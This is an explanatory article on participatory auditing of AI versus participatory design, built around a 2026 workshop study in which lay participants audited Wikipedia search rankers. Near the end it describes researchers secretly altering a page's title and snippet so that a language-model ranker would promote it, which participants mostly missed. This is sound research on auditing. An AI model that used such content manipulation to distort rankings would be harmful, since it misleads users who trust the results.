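# Participatory auditing and participatory design: judging existing AI systems by standards their users set

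## What audits and participatory design are

In participatory auditing, the people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or who live with its decisions, set the standards by which it is judged. Participatory design is an older practice in which such people help make or change a system. A participatory audit of a search engine might produce a written judgement that the results favour one region, while a participatory design project on the same search engine might produce a new filter. The two practices are easy to confuse because both rely on people who may have no training in AI, and both tend to run as workshops with sticky notes and group discussion.

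### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. The definition appears in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of ISO 19011. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives, but permits their use elsewhere if the auditors have the right competence. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2018 wording of the same definition for audits by people without a background in AI.

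A restaurant hygiene inspection has all the parts of an audit. The *object*, or what is being examined, is the kitchen and how the staff run it. A *criterion* is a requirement against which the auditor compares evidence. It may come from a law, a contract, a company policy or an industry standard. A rule that chilled food must stay at 8 °C or colder is a usable criterion because an inspector can check it with a thermometer, unlike a rule to "keep the food safe". *Evidence* consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and that someone else could verify, such as a probe reading of 11 °C or a temperature log that the staff stopped filling in on Tuesday. The *finding* is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion. Here, the finding is that the kitchen does not conform or, in ISO's term for legal requirements, does not comply. The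 inspector makes similar findings on handwashing and pests, then weighs them all to reach an overall conclusion, such as the rating on the restaurant's door.

The remaining part is *independence*. The inspector works for the local council and has no ties to the restaurant. ISO asked auditors in the 2018 edition to be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, and always to act without bias or conflict of interest. Independence is still among the seven principles of the 2026 edition. It comes in degrees. A head chef who checks the fridge carries out an internal, or first-party, audit. A hotel that inspects the caterer it buys from carries out a second-party audit. Certification bodies and government agencies, such as the council, carry out what ISO calls third-party audits. The principles are meant to ensure that auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions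 in similar circumstances.

Under ISO's guidelines, audit findings can point to opportunities for improvement, and audits give an organisation information it can act on. But the finding about the fridge is complete once the inspector has recorded it, whether or not anyone mends the fridge.

Specialists chose 8 °C without the diners, who bear the consequences of a warm fridge, and few diners would want it otherwise. It is much less obvious that specialists know which requirements to write down for a search engine or a hospital risk score, and participatory auditing starts from that doubt.

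### How audits of algorithms began

Early audits of algorithms were run by outside researchers who suspected discrimination. They usually had no access to the code, so they entered searches that differed in one respect and compared the results. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known American case in which advertisements for arrest records were significantly more likely to appear on Google searches for names associated with African Americans than on searches for names associated with white people. Other researchers searched for images of occupations and found that "CEO" returned mostly white men. Wilson and Caliskan applied the method to hiring. They took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity, and had a ranking system order them against a job description. Their audit has the same parts as the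 hygiene inspection: the ranking system is the object, the rankings are the evidence, and the criterion, which the researchers chose themselves, is equal treatment of equal qualifications.

Companies also took up first-party auditing, in which they examine their own products, and some invited users to help. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, studied 12 practitioners who had tried to enlist users in finding fairness problems in their own firms' products. Nine did this as part of their main job. The other three had started on their own initiative, to make a stronger case when they pressed colleagues to fix such problems.

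Companies later began commissioning audits from outside experts, often with a regulator in mind. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, note that regulatory pressure or a company's wish to manage perceived risks frequently drives an audit, and that other auditors then struggle to transfer or repeat its method. Rezk and colleagues warn that when a legal requirement is ambiguous, the auditor has discretion over what counts as meeting it, so a platform that chooses its own auditor has an incentive to pick one with convenient benchmarks.

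Research on AI auditing has grown quickly. A systematic review by Birhane and colleagues, summarised by Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, identified over 300 works from five years and divided the process into four stages: discovering harms, identifying standards, analysing performance, and communicating the results. Experts have done most of this work, but the Eticas Foundation objects that auditors can only test the hypotheses that occur to them, and people who live with an algorithm may have noticed something else. The foundation is also wary of handing the job to individual users, as technology companies do when they offer bounties for reports of bias, because each user then has to build a technical case alone.

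### Participatory design and its two aims

Participatory design began with trade unions. In 1970 the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union passed the resolution that led to the first project. Kristen Nygaard, of the Norwegian computing centre Norsk Regnesentral, and Olav Terje Bergo then worked with the union on planning, control and data processing in enterprises, taking the employees' perspective throughout, according to *Designing Democracy*. Successor projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS) and Denmark (DUE), where the "D" in both acronyms stands for democracy or democratic. Bauhaus Dessau, the design institution, dates the Norwegian project to 1971–73, DEMOS to 1975–79 and DUE to 1977–80. According to *Creating Conditions Participation*, these projects developed strategies and techniques for workers to influence the design and use of computers at work.

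UTOPIA, the best known of the projects, focused more on the tools themselves. It started in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions, according to Sjögren and Sundblad in *Co-operative Design*. Designers and graphic workers taught one another their trades. They built cheap mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist and acted out a working day with them, so the workers could get a feel for the job before anyone had decided on the technology. The project ended with a working system called TIPS. Several newspapers tested it, and a maker of image-processing systems eventually bought it, according to *Bringing Design to Software*.

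From early on, participatory design aimed both to make better tools and to give more power to the people who would work with them. In *Scandinavian Design*, a first-hand account, Ehn describes the collaboration between researchers and unions as resting on "a strong commitment to the idea of industrial democracy". An employer can achieve the first aim without the second by consulting workers to get better software while keeping all the power to decide.

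In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examine how this tradition has been applied to AI. As AI spread through hiring, healthcare, education and content moderation, more people called for the affected communities to help design it. Some made the instrumental argument that participation gives better outcomes, which could mean outcomes closer to people's needs or more profitable ones. Others made the normative argument that people have a claim to be included in decisions that affect them. Delgado and colleagues also distinguish participatory design from user-centred design and co-design. In user-centred design, the most common process in industry, designers ask users what they need and have them assess the results. Co-design involves stakeholders creatively throughout, but usually without participatory design's explicit political aim of equalising power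 between designers and everyone else.

Participatory research projects on AI have kept little of that ambition. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that reported participatory work on AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects aimed to improve the user experience and let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds, and none let them decide against using AI. Project leads picked the participants in 74 cases. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Very few of the projects went beyond consulting people to share decisions with them. The sample leans towards computing conferences, so it may miss community projects that never produced a paper.

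Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation washing", which means calling a process participatory to make it seem legitimate without changing who holds power. The findings of a later survey seem more encouraging. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found participation most often in formulating the problem, evaluating the system and governing it. The more encouraging findings are partly due to selection, since Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects and included only those with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Even in these projects, participation was less common in building or training the model. Evaluation, where participation was more common, is the stage at which a design project most resembles an audit.

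### Who takes part

An *end-user* operates a system or reads its output. A *decision subject* is a person about whom a system makes or informs a decision, whether or not that person uses the system. For example, Scotland's health service uses a tool called SPARRA to estimate how likely a patient is to need emergency admission to hospital within the next year. The doctor who reads the score is an end-user, and the patient is a decision subject. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people want to know about automated decisions, recruited job-seekers as decision subjects for a system that predicts employment prospects. It notes that decision subjects may look for ways to contest or change a decision, so their interest in the system differs from that of the employment adviser who consults it. One person can be both an end-user and a decision subject, as when someone looks up their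 own name in a search engine.

A *lay auditor* is a participant who audits without training in AI or auditing. End-users and decision subjects can be lay auditors, and so can experts in other fields, such as a surgeon who knows the hospital well but not the statistics behind its risk score. The Glasgow-led team behind much of this research held workshops on SPARRA and on a prototype for assessing children's attachment to their caregivers. The 17 lay auditors included patient representatives, teachers and parents (University of Glasgow, *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*, 2026).

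Decision subjects are harder to reach than end-users, and most practitioners do not involve them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed practitioners about whom they involve. Typical end-users took part in 58% of cases. Only 11% of respondents involved affected people who were not users, although 32% acknowledged that their system affected such people. The survey covers development rather than audits, but an audit that recruits the same way will take its standards mostly from users.

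### The 2026 definition of participatory auditing

Rezk and colleagues define participatory auditing as the evaluation of a system against "normative standards defined by the stakeholders who experience its impacts", rather than standards defined by experts. A normative standard is a statement of how a system ought to behave. In their three workshops, 21 people examined search rankings, and one wrote that results should not be biased towards a certain region. Rezk and colleagues contrast this practice with participatory design, which they say aims to improve systems through user input. Participatory auditing, as they describe it, evaluates a system that already exists and aims for accountability, meaning roughly that whoever is responsible for the system must answer for it to somebody with the power to judge.

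The definition itself includes only the element about standards. Rezk and colleagues take it from Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026). *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* describes audits "throughout the entire AI development pipeline", which includes stages when there may be no finished system to examine. The lay auditors in that study wanted to be involved from the design stage onwards. Audits this early can still count as judging existing systems if "existing" means that there is enough to judge, either a prototype or a written specification. But the designers are still at work at that point, and the findings can go straight into the next version.

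Whether audits aim at accountability is even less settled. O'Hara and colleagues cite research that treats accountability as the primary goal of AI auditing. But the University of Glasgow, announcing results from the same research project, presents participatory audits as a way to prevent problems and build better applications. Rezk and colleagues describe a very similar purpose for participatory design.

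## The 2026 search-ranking workshops that stated the distinction

Rezk and colleagues distinguished auditing from design to explain their own study. They ran its three workshops, each two and a half hours long, in November and December 2025 to learn which harms people notice when invited to audit search results, and where such an audit has difficulty. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency accepted their paper in March 2026. All six researchers worked on PHAWM, a project that develops methods for participatory auditing, so they had an interest in the method doing well. They still included a task that the method might fail, and it largely failed.

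### The participants and the search engine

The researchers advertised with posters and mailing lists at the University of Glasgow. They chose 21 of the 32 applicants to get a range of ages, backgrounds and reasons for taking part, and paid each participant £40. The groups had four, nine and eight members. Applicants did not need to know about AI, but they had to express an interest in the topic.

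The range of participants was still narrow. Seventeen of the 21 were under 35, and every group included postgraduate students. Others included a retired educator, an analytics manager and a service designer. All of them took part as end-users. Rezk and colleagues say that future work should include content creators, platform workers and marginalised communities missing from their sample. The study did not seek out the people whose biographies the search engine ranked, though they are its closest equivalent to decision subjects.

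The search engine covered a snapshot of the English-language Wikipedia and could order its results in two ways. BM25, a long-established formula, scores each page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for page length. MonoT5, which Nogueira, Jiang and Lin introduced in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020), is a language model that reorders the results of a keyword search by how likely it estimates each page is to be relevant. In the workshops it reordered BM25's top 100 results, so it could move a page from 90th place to first but could not show a page outside that top 100.

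### A practice audit of TikTok

The first 20 minutes introduced auditing. After a short slide presentation, each group audited TikTok against Article 27(1) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022). The article requires online platforms that use recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next, to set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options for users to change or influence those parameters.

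The facilitators went through TikTok's support pages and terms, asking whether the platform met each part of the requirement and what counts as a meaningful option rather than ordinary use of the app. Rezk and colleagues do not report what the groups decided, but professional auditors have disagreed on this question. As Fabbri recounts in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG, TikTok's official auditor, gave the platform a negative verdict on Article 27(1) in 2024. KPMG held that an option must be a tool beyond ordinary interactions such as liking a video, and it did not count general settings or controls that only filter out some content. Another firm, EY, passed Instagram on the same article, though most of Instagram's controls were everyday actions such as saving, following and hiding.

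The wording allows an even laxer reading. A platform must set out "any options" it has, which could mean that a platform with none has nothing to describe. The workshop protocol read the article as requiring platforms to offer options, much as KPMG did.

Next, the participants watched a live Wikipedia search for "chemist" and scrolled through the first 50 to 100 results. The results mixed scientists with pharmacies, and the biographies lacked gender and ethnic diversity. The facilitators asked whether anything was missing. The participants had therefore seen and discussed one skewed list before anyone asked them for their own standards.

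### What mattered to the participants

Participants then had 15 minutes to write individually, on sticky notes, what mattered to them in ranked search results. The instructions suggested fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency, relevance "or anything else that comes to mind", so the standards may not have been entirely the participants' own.

Rezk and colleagues later coded the notes and transcripts by theme. The lead author did the initial coding and discussed it with the others. Relevance came up 22 times, lack of bias 15, accuracy 12 and user control 9. These figures count occurrences of a theme, so one participant could account for several.

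The participants tied "relevance" to evidence and trustworthiness as well as to the match between query and page. One wanted scientific articles when searching for something medical. They counted commercial influence as bias, along with political and regional slant, and one note asked for results "not driven by marketing". Another participant wanted to customise the ranking parameters. The notes served as the standards for the rest of the session.

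### A perfect score for "famous doctor"

The four search tasks took about an hour. In the first two, participants typed "famous doctor" and looked at the top ten results, first from BM25 and then from MonoT5. The researchers chose this query because a keyword ranker handles it badly. A page can contain both words without being about a famous doctor.

To confirm that the rankers really differed, the researchers scored both with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of how near the top the relevant results are. If $rel_i$ is the relevance of the result in position $i$, then

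$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i rel_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

A relevant page counts fully in first place, for 0.63 in second and for 0.29 in tenth. The best possible order scores 1.

| Query | Ranker | NDCG | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "famous doctor" | BM25 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "famous doctor" | MonoT5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Tylenol" | BM25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
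| "Tylenol" | MonoT5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Mean average precision is another measure that rewards relevant results near the top. It would also have been 1 if MonoT5 had ordered the whole list perfectly, so the NDCG of 1 was presumably calculated from only the top few places. Only the first author judged which pages were relevant.

Participants found BM25 too literal, but they mostly attributed this to the limits of a simple machine. They preferred MonoT5, and one called it more suitable because it listed mostly people. They then looked at who those people were, and one note reads, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European. Mostly, but not all medical". The writer evidently did not think that every result was a medical doctor, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect relevance score. The rest of the note is about whether the people were dead, male or European. NDCG does not measure these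 things, so ten relevant biographies of European men score the same as ten of anyone else.

Rezk and colleagues argue that the contrast shows participatory auditing can reveal where technical measures fall short of users' experience. The example supports this for measures of relevance, but experts also have measures of fairness and had applied them to the same collection of pages. The Wikipedia snapshot came from a competition for search systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). According to the *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), competitors were asked to produce rankings that gave fair exposure to articles about different parts of the world. The organizers also assessed fairness by the gender of the people in biographies, but did not tell competitors beforehand which personal attribute they would use.

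Rezk and colleagues object that experts defined the competition's goals. But they did not report a fairness score for "famous doctor", so we can't tell whether the participants saw anything in the gender and geography of the results that such a score would have missed. A score would more likely have missed the question in one note about what metric the system used "to rank/describe fame", because it can show that most of the famous doctors are men without anyone having asked what made them famous.

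The researchers also report that participants saw harm in encountering Western sources repeatedly across many searches, which a score for a single query cannot capture. Participants could not have observed this directly in the workshops, because they ran only two queries on the test system, both chosen for them. They must have drawn largely on their experience of other search engines.

### Where the controls came in

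In the third task, participants searched for "famous doctor" again with a fuller interface. They could switch between the rankers, now labelled "Generic Keyword Search" and "AI-Powered Ranking". They could also see and filter by details such as the country an article was about, its page views and the languages it was available in. An "auto-fairness" function evened out representation across these details. Participants wrote down what they expected each control to do, tried it, and then wrote down what it did.

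The extra information helped participants recognise patterns of bias, but many felt that the controls came too late in the process. One compared the filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Technical research cited by Rezk and colleagues supports this complaint. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis found that when the first stage of a search under-represents a group of pages, reordering the results is unlikely to correct this fully. In the workshops, BM25 selected the 100 candidates that MonoT5 then reordered.

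Participants also marked where they needed more information on a diagram of the search process, which ran from the collection of pages through the ranking model and its logic to the interface. Many wanted to know where the pages came from. A participant with experience in education recalled teaching students to check web addresses, using the example of a site that was full of awful claims about Nelson Mandela and turned out to belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Others asked what standards the system used to rank its results. They wanted to work out which part of the system was to blame for a bad result. But finding the cause was little use to them if they could do nothing about it, and Rezk and colleagues warn that transparency without recourse may create "an illusion of accountability".

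### The planted result

For the last task, the query was "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and the interface showed only MonoT5's top five results. The researchers had secretly altered the title and snippet of one biography so that MonoT5 would overrate it, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. They kept the list short to make the odd result easier to spot.

The participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine. One wrote in a note that the results were "quite relevant", with a good mix of the definition of Tylenol and related things. Some participants began to doubt the biography only after the facilitators had prompted the groups several times to look more closely at individual results. One noticed that the snippet read strangely and listed Tylenol twice among the advertised brands, and guessed that it was a hallucination. Another suspected a publicity stunt. After the facilitators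 revealed what they had done, a participant wrote, "I thought AI would be wiser."

Rezk and colleagues attribute the lapse to trust. MonoT5 had handled "famous doctor" correctly when BM25 had not, so the participants came to see it as competent and stopped checking its results. The researchers call this "convincing wrongness", meaning results coherent enough that people do not notice the distortion unless told to look. They conclude that telling people they are auditing is not enough to make them critical. They acknowledge that the researchers rather than the participants discovered this limit of the method, by watching the participants miss the planted result.

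Some of the participants' later comments support the explanation. One said that when an AI gives people something, "we take it as truth". But every group saw the planted result after the same three tasks, and no group saw a similar one in a BM25 list, so the study cannot separate trust from other causes. The label "AI-Powered Ranking" in the third task may have made participants trust MonoT5 more, regardless of how it had performed earlier. The biography was also less out of place than it sounds, because it must have contained the word "Tylenol". MonoT5 reorders only pages that a keyword search has found, and the biography normally ranked 17th for that one-word query.

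The participants had still criticised MonoT5 in the second task, objecting to the dead European men in its results, but they assumed that the ranker was working as intended. The "chemist" search had taught them to look for a skewed set of people, but nothing before the last task had taught them to look for tampering. Rezk and colleagues allow for this when they write that users learn to look for certain problems and overlook others. Practice may therefore explain why the participants missed the tampering just as well as trust does. The researchers also say that the introduction to auditing was brief and that critical engagement may need active support.

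### Four kinds of impact

In the final 25 minutes, the groups turned from this search engine to search in general. They wrote down causes and effects, covering good and bad consequences for themselves, their communities and society. Then they filled in a large matrix with these consequences as rows and the properties they had listed on sticky notes at the start, such as relevance and accuracy, as columns. For each cell, they discussed how the property might be connected to the consequence.

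The participants linked bias and a lack of diversity to stereotypes, propaganda and political polarisation. One said that inaccurate results "waste more time". Another worried that two or three companies control most AI tools and can use them to serve their own bias. A third replied that when such companies shift politically, the effect may be stronger in English-language and Western contexts than in local ones that matter less to the companies. The groups also mentioned benefits, such as exploring a subject more widely, but usually thought these depended on the user's intentions or the system's design.

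Rezk and colleagues sorted the concerns from all the workshops into a taxonomy with four categories:

| Category | Participants' concerns |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (what people come to believe) | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust, queries that the system misunderstands, the effort of judging what is credible |
| Representational (who and what appears) | Missing minority or alternative perspectives, results that are too alike |
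| Infrastructural (how the system works and who runs it) | Unclear origins of the pages, no recourse, openness to manipulation, power concentrated in a few providers |
| Downstream social (what follows in society) | Polarisation, stereotypes, exclusion of marginalised perspectives, agenda-setting, unfair advantages for content optimised with AI |

This taxonomy is specific to search and comes from people who were using a search engine as they talked, whereas other researchers have compiled general taxonomies of AI harms from incident databases and literature surveys. Rezk and colleagues consider the infrastructural category especially distinctive. The workshop itself influenced part of that category, because the facilitators had just revealed a manipulated result and then used manipulation as their example of a cause and its effect.

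The entries also differ in how much evidence the workshops could provide for them. Participants could see for themselves that the results were too alike and that the interface offered no way to report a result. The entries on social impacts, such as political polarisation, are hypotheses about search engines in general. A prototype built for three workshops could not have had such effects, so testing these hypotheses would take other methods.

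### Why the researchers called it an audit

Rezk and colleagues briefly explain how the workshops differ from participatory design. "The key distinction is intent," they write, and "the objective is accountability, not system improvement." They count the workshops as auditing because the participants judged the systems against their own normative values, which the researchers trace to the TikTok exercise. They say the planted result also served an audit function, since the intended output was a taxonomy of impacts and a view of the gaps in accountability. Whether the workshops meet the researchers' own definition of participatory auditing is a separate question.

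The researchers built the search engine that the participants audited. They give three reasons: they would know exactly which data and models it used, they needed control over the ranking to plant a result, and real Wikipedia pages and real ranking algorithms would keep the exercise realistic.

The participants also asked for new features: a filter to reduce ambiguity, a way to narrow the search term and a means of reporting irrelevant or harmful results. They made some of these requests in answer to a direct question. When they marked up the diagram of the search process, they used yellow notes for the information they needed and green notes for the "changes or improvements" they would like to see.

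## How an audit differs from a design exercise

An audit ends in a finding, which is a judgement on whether something meets a criterion, while a design exercise ends in a decision or proposal about what a system should be. In the search workshops, a note that the results favour one region could have gone into a finding, while a green note asking for a filter contributed to design. Rezk and colleagues instead distinguish the two by intent, which is accountability in an audit and a better system in a design exercise.

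An audit produces findings, which others can check. If an auditor reports that eight of the top ten results are about Europeans, anyone with the list can check the count. A design exercise produces proposals, such as a request for a region filter, which are neither true nor false. People can still object that the filter may be expensive or may hide the problem without fixing it.

### Six points of comparison

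The last column of this table marks the differences that an audit could not lose without becoming something else.

| | Participatory audit | Participatory design | Essential or typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A system, prototype or specification definite enough to check | A system that people want to make or change | Essential: auditors need something to check |
| Timing | Usually after the system exists | Usually before or during development | Typical |
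| Source of the standard | The people affected by the system | Participants' needs and preferences, which nobody has to turn into a standard | Essential: every audit needs a standard, and a participatory audit takes it from affected people |
| Output | A finding | A design, a change, a proposal or a decision not to build | Essential |
| Addressee | A regulator, the public or the organisation's own management | Whoever can make the change, ideally including the participants | Typical |
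| Test of success | The finding is correct and others can check it | The result suits the participants and they had a real say in it | Essential: it follows from the output |

An audit typically has an addressee but doesn't need one, because auditing and accountability have different requirements. *Data Patching* (2026) lists a standard among the things an audit needs, and says that accountability also requires an "accountable actor" who can explain a problem or respond to it, such as a developer, a vendor or a public agency. Without such an actor, people can still audit a system, but nobody answers for what they find. The timing of an audit mainly affects how long its findings stay valid, since an update to the system can make them obsolete.

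Design projects and audits can both end in a report, so the form of the output isn't enough to tell them apart. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory machine-learning projects and turn participants' contributions into material for a system. In seven of the 18 cases, the main product was information, with no model or dataset. The reader has to look at whether a report judges a system or proposes one.

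Three related practices are also easy to confuse with audits. An impact assessment forecasts how a system may affect people, often before the system exists, whereas an auditor compares evidence with a criterion. Usability testing shows whether people can operate a system and where they get stuck, so a heavily biased search engine can do very well. Red teamers try to make a system fail, and one success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show whether the system meets a standard.

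### Identical notes for a product team and a regulator

Suppose a facilitator runs the same workshop in Leeds and in Bristol. Twelve people in each city try the same search engine, and the two groups write identical notes. One note reads, "Eight of the top ten are European. Results should not favour one region." The facilitator sends the Leeds notes to the company's product team and the Bristol notes to a regulator. Was the Leeds workshop a design exercise and the Bristol workshop an audit?

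Whether the exercise is an audit doesn't depend on who receives the notes. If the product team applies the standard in the note, checks the count and records that the search engine fails, it has carried out an internal audit. A regulator has audited nothing if it only files the notes as ideas for a consultation on future rules. A finding can exist either way, but a regulator can question the company from outside and impose a penalty, which a product team cannot do. This affects whether the company has to answer for the finding.

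Intent doesn't distinguish an audit from a design exercise either. Suppose the facilitator meant the Leeds workshop to improve the product and the Bristol workshop to hold the company to account, and then the post office swaps the envelopes. The regulator receives the Leeds notes, but they contain the same standard and the same count as the Bristol notes, so they support the same conclusions. It may also be unclear whose intent counts. The facilitator may want accountability, the company paying for the room may want a better product, and some participants may have come for the fee.

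Intent matters before the notes are written, because it changes what people do. A facilitator who plans an audit will probably fix the standard before anyone searches, try more than one query, save the results and record where the search engine did well. These steps are optional for a facilitator who wants ideas for the next version. The thought experiment leaves out this effect by assuming that the notes come out the same. In practice they would probably differ, so it is still worth asking organisers what they intend.

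An audit therefore differs from a design exercise in its output. The note in both envelopes contains a standard and some evidence, and whoever receives it, it becomes a finding once someone adds the only missing part, a judgement that the search engine fails. If the note had read "Add a region filter", both workshops would have produced a design idea, even if someone had posted it to a regulator.

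To judge a system, a person only has to intend to state that it fails the standard. A product manager who wants nothing except a better search engine can make that judgement.

A finding alone does not make an audit. ISO's definition also requires a systematic, independent and documented process, which a customer complaint lacks. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines independence as being able to reach a conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. The Bristol workshop is independent in this sense only if its facilitator does not depend on the company, regardless of who receives the findings.

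The search workshops were research into how people audit and, judged by their output, only partly an audit themselves. The participants did evaluate the rankings against their own standards, as the definition of participatory auditing requires. But the researchers produced a taxonomy of impacts, not a judgement of whether either ranker met a given standard. They came closest to one when they reported that MonoT5's results for "famous doctor" leaned towards male, European biographies. They could have compared this with the participant's note about regional bias and produced a finding. The workshops also held no one to account, since the researchers had built the search engine themselves.

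### Formative and summative evaluation

Evaluation theorists have argued over a similar distinction since 1967, when Michael Scriven named two roles for evaluating a school curriculum. Formative evaluation helps people improve the curriculum while they are still working on it. Summative evaluation helps administrators decide whether the finished curriculum improves on the alternatives enough to justify its cost, as Wiliam (2006) recounts in *Formative Assessment*. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Bob Stake's analogy that evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

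The analogy of the cook and the guests changes both who tastes and when, so it does not show which matters. When a company invites users to examine an unfinished product, the guests are tasting while the cook can still change the dish. For Scriven, an evaluation's purpose determines whether it is formative or summative. Clinton and Hattie accordingly list as a fallacy the idea that the two are intrinsically different types, since people can interpret the results of one test for either purpose.

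Scriven's distinction between formative and summative evaluation differs from the one between design and auditing, because both kinds of evaluation judge how good something is, while design need not judge anything. A company that audits its own product to improve it is doing formative evaluation, but it is still auditing. Rezk and colleagues combine the two distinctions when they contrast improving a system with holding someone accountable for it. Because an audit can also aim at improvement, intent cannot separate it from a design exercise, though it can separate audits for improvement from audits for accountability.

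Even for evaluations, theorists disagree about how much intent matters. Clinton and Hattie call an evaluation formative when evaluators design and deliver it with the aim of improvement, whether or not improvement follows. Wiliam calls an assessment formative only if someone uses the information to change what would otherwise have happened. By Wiliam's test, the Leeds workshop was not formative if the product team never used the notes, and the Bristol workshop became formative if the regulator's questions led the company to change its ranking. This test can show afterwards what a workshop achieved, but a facilitator has to tell participants what their work is for before anyone knows whether it will be used, and so can only go by the aim.

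Scriven later concluded, in *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*, that evaluation for accountability does not deserve a category of its own. Asking in a legal or auditing context whether a programme used its resources well is essentially asking whether an earlier decision about the programme was justified. An audit for accountability would then be a summative evaluation, and a participatory one would be a summative evaluation in which affected people set the standard.

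People without training in evaluation were taking part in evaluations long before anyone wrote about participatory auditing of AI. According to the resource site BetterEvaluation, J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore described two streams of this participatory evaluation in 1998. The practical stream involves people to improve problem-solving and decisions, and its central function is to get organisations to use the results. The transformative stream aims at social justice and, according to Participatory Methods, at empowering oppressed groups. Participatory design has a similar division between making better tools and giving workers more power. An exercise's aim, practical or political, therefore doesn't show whether it is an audit or a design exercise.

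Accountability does not always serve the participants either. *Participatory evaluation for development* (Chouinard and Cousins, 2013) cites arguments that evaluation in development aid mostly serves donors' interest in accountability, at the expense of what national governments and local organisations want to learn. For example, villagers might help evaluate a new well and find that the evaluation was mainly for a donor in another country.

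### Companies that ask users to audit

By 2022 several technology companies had begun asking users to look for problems in their products. Twitter, for example, had offered a bounty in 2021 for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Deng, Guo and colleagues studied 12 practitioners from nine companies, who did quite different things under the name of auditing. One team paid crowd workers to flag offensive sentences and found many that its language model had failed to recognise. This has the parts of a simple audit, and the standard is the workers' sense of what is offensive.

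Another team was building a model to predict who would donate to a client. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database was full of "rich white people" and changed how it formulated the problem and developed its models. The discovery about the database still counts as a finding, even though it led to a redesign. User audits that lead to product fixes can therefore be real audits, as long as somebody records what the system failed at before fixing it.

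The weakness of company-run user audits is the company's control over them. Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to react to two sketches of how user audits might run. In the developer-led version, the product team chooses what to audit, who is eligible and how the audit proceeds. In the user-led version, users make these choices and write the reports, while the company's practitioners see only the resulting data. Several practitioners thought that user-led audits would bring deeper criticism. One pointed out that users might believe a product should not exist, but would have little chance to say so if the team had only asked them to look for mistakes.

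The practitioners also thought that user-led audits carried the greatest risk of bad publicity. One thought that a report from users would be very valuable "if it only goes to us", and asked how the company could hold users accountable for what they did with their findings, so that they did not ruin its reputation. This reverses the usual idea of accountability, in which the company answers for what users find.

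Whoever controls the audit also decides which findings count. One practitioner said that business teams sometimes ignored reports from users outside the target audience. When developers asked another practitioner what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. Percentages are a poor fit for this kind of audit because, as a third practitioner explained, the one auditor who objects to something everyone else accepts may have spotted the problem.

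Later tools have given users more help without changing who receives their reports. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that helps users document harms from image generators and produce reports for AI practitioners. The eventual aim is to let users hold AI companies accountable, and the paper calls for further research and policy on the unequal power between users who audit and practitioners who read the results. A better reporting tool cannot remove that inequality, because it does not oblige practitioners to reply.

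Much of what companies call participation involves no auditing. In the survey by Kallina, Bohné and Singh, practitioners engaged outsiders mainly through prototypes (42%) or usability testing (41%). When they brought people in earlier, they usually held only a few consultations.

### Audits without a finished system, and designs that end without one

Lay auditors have asked for audits at the design stage, when there may be only documents to examine. Documents are enough for some criteria. For example, if a hospital risk score must not use patients' postcodes, auditors can read the list of planned inputs and find that the specification fails. But until there is a model to test, they can only predict whether the score will meet a requirement to be equally accurate for rural and urban patients.

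Scriven calls the evaluation of something that does not yet exist "preformative". Its purpose is to improve a possible product or programme, and it includes estimates of costs and long-term effects. Scriven thinks experts can assess a new technology before it exists, though with high risk. A design-stage audit can therefore contain both findings about a specification and forecasts about the system, and the auditors should label them differently. The forecasts are impact assessment, even when the same people produce both.

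Auditors who stay involved from the design stage on also lose some independence. They comment on the specification, the designers adopt some of their suggestions, and the auditors then judge a system that is partly their own work. Scriven warns of "co-authorship bias" in evaluations that repeatedly feed back into a project. He also mentions a "rejected suitor" bias, presumably in evaluators whose advice the designers turned down.

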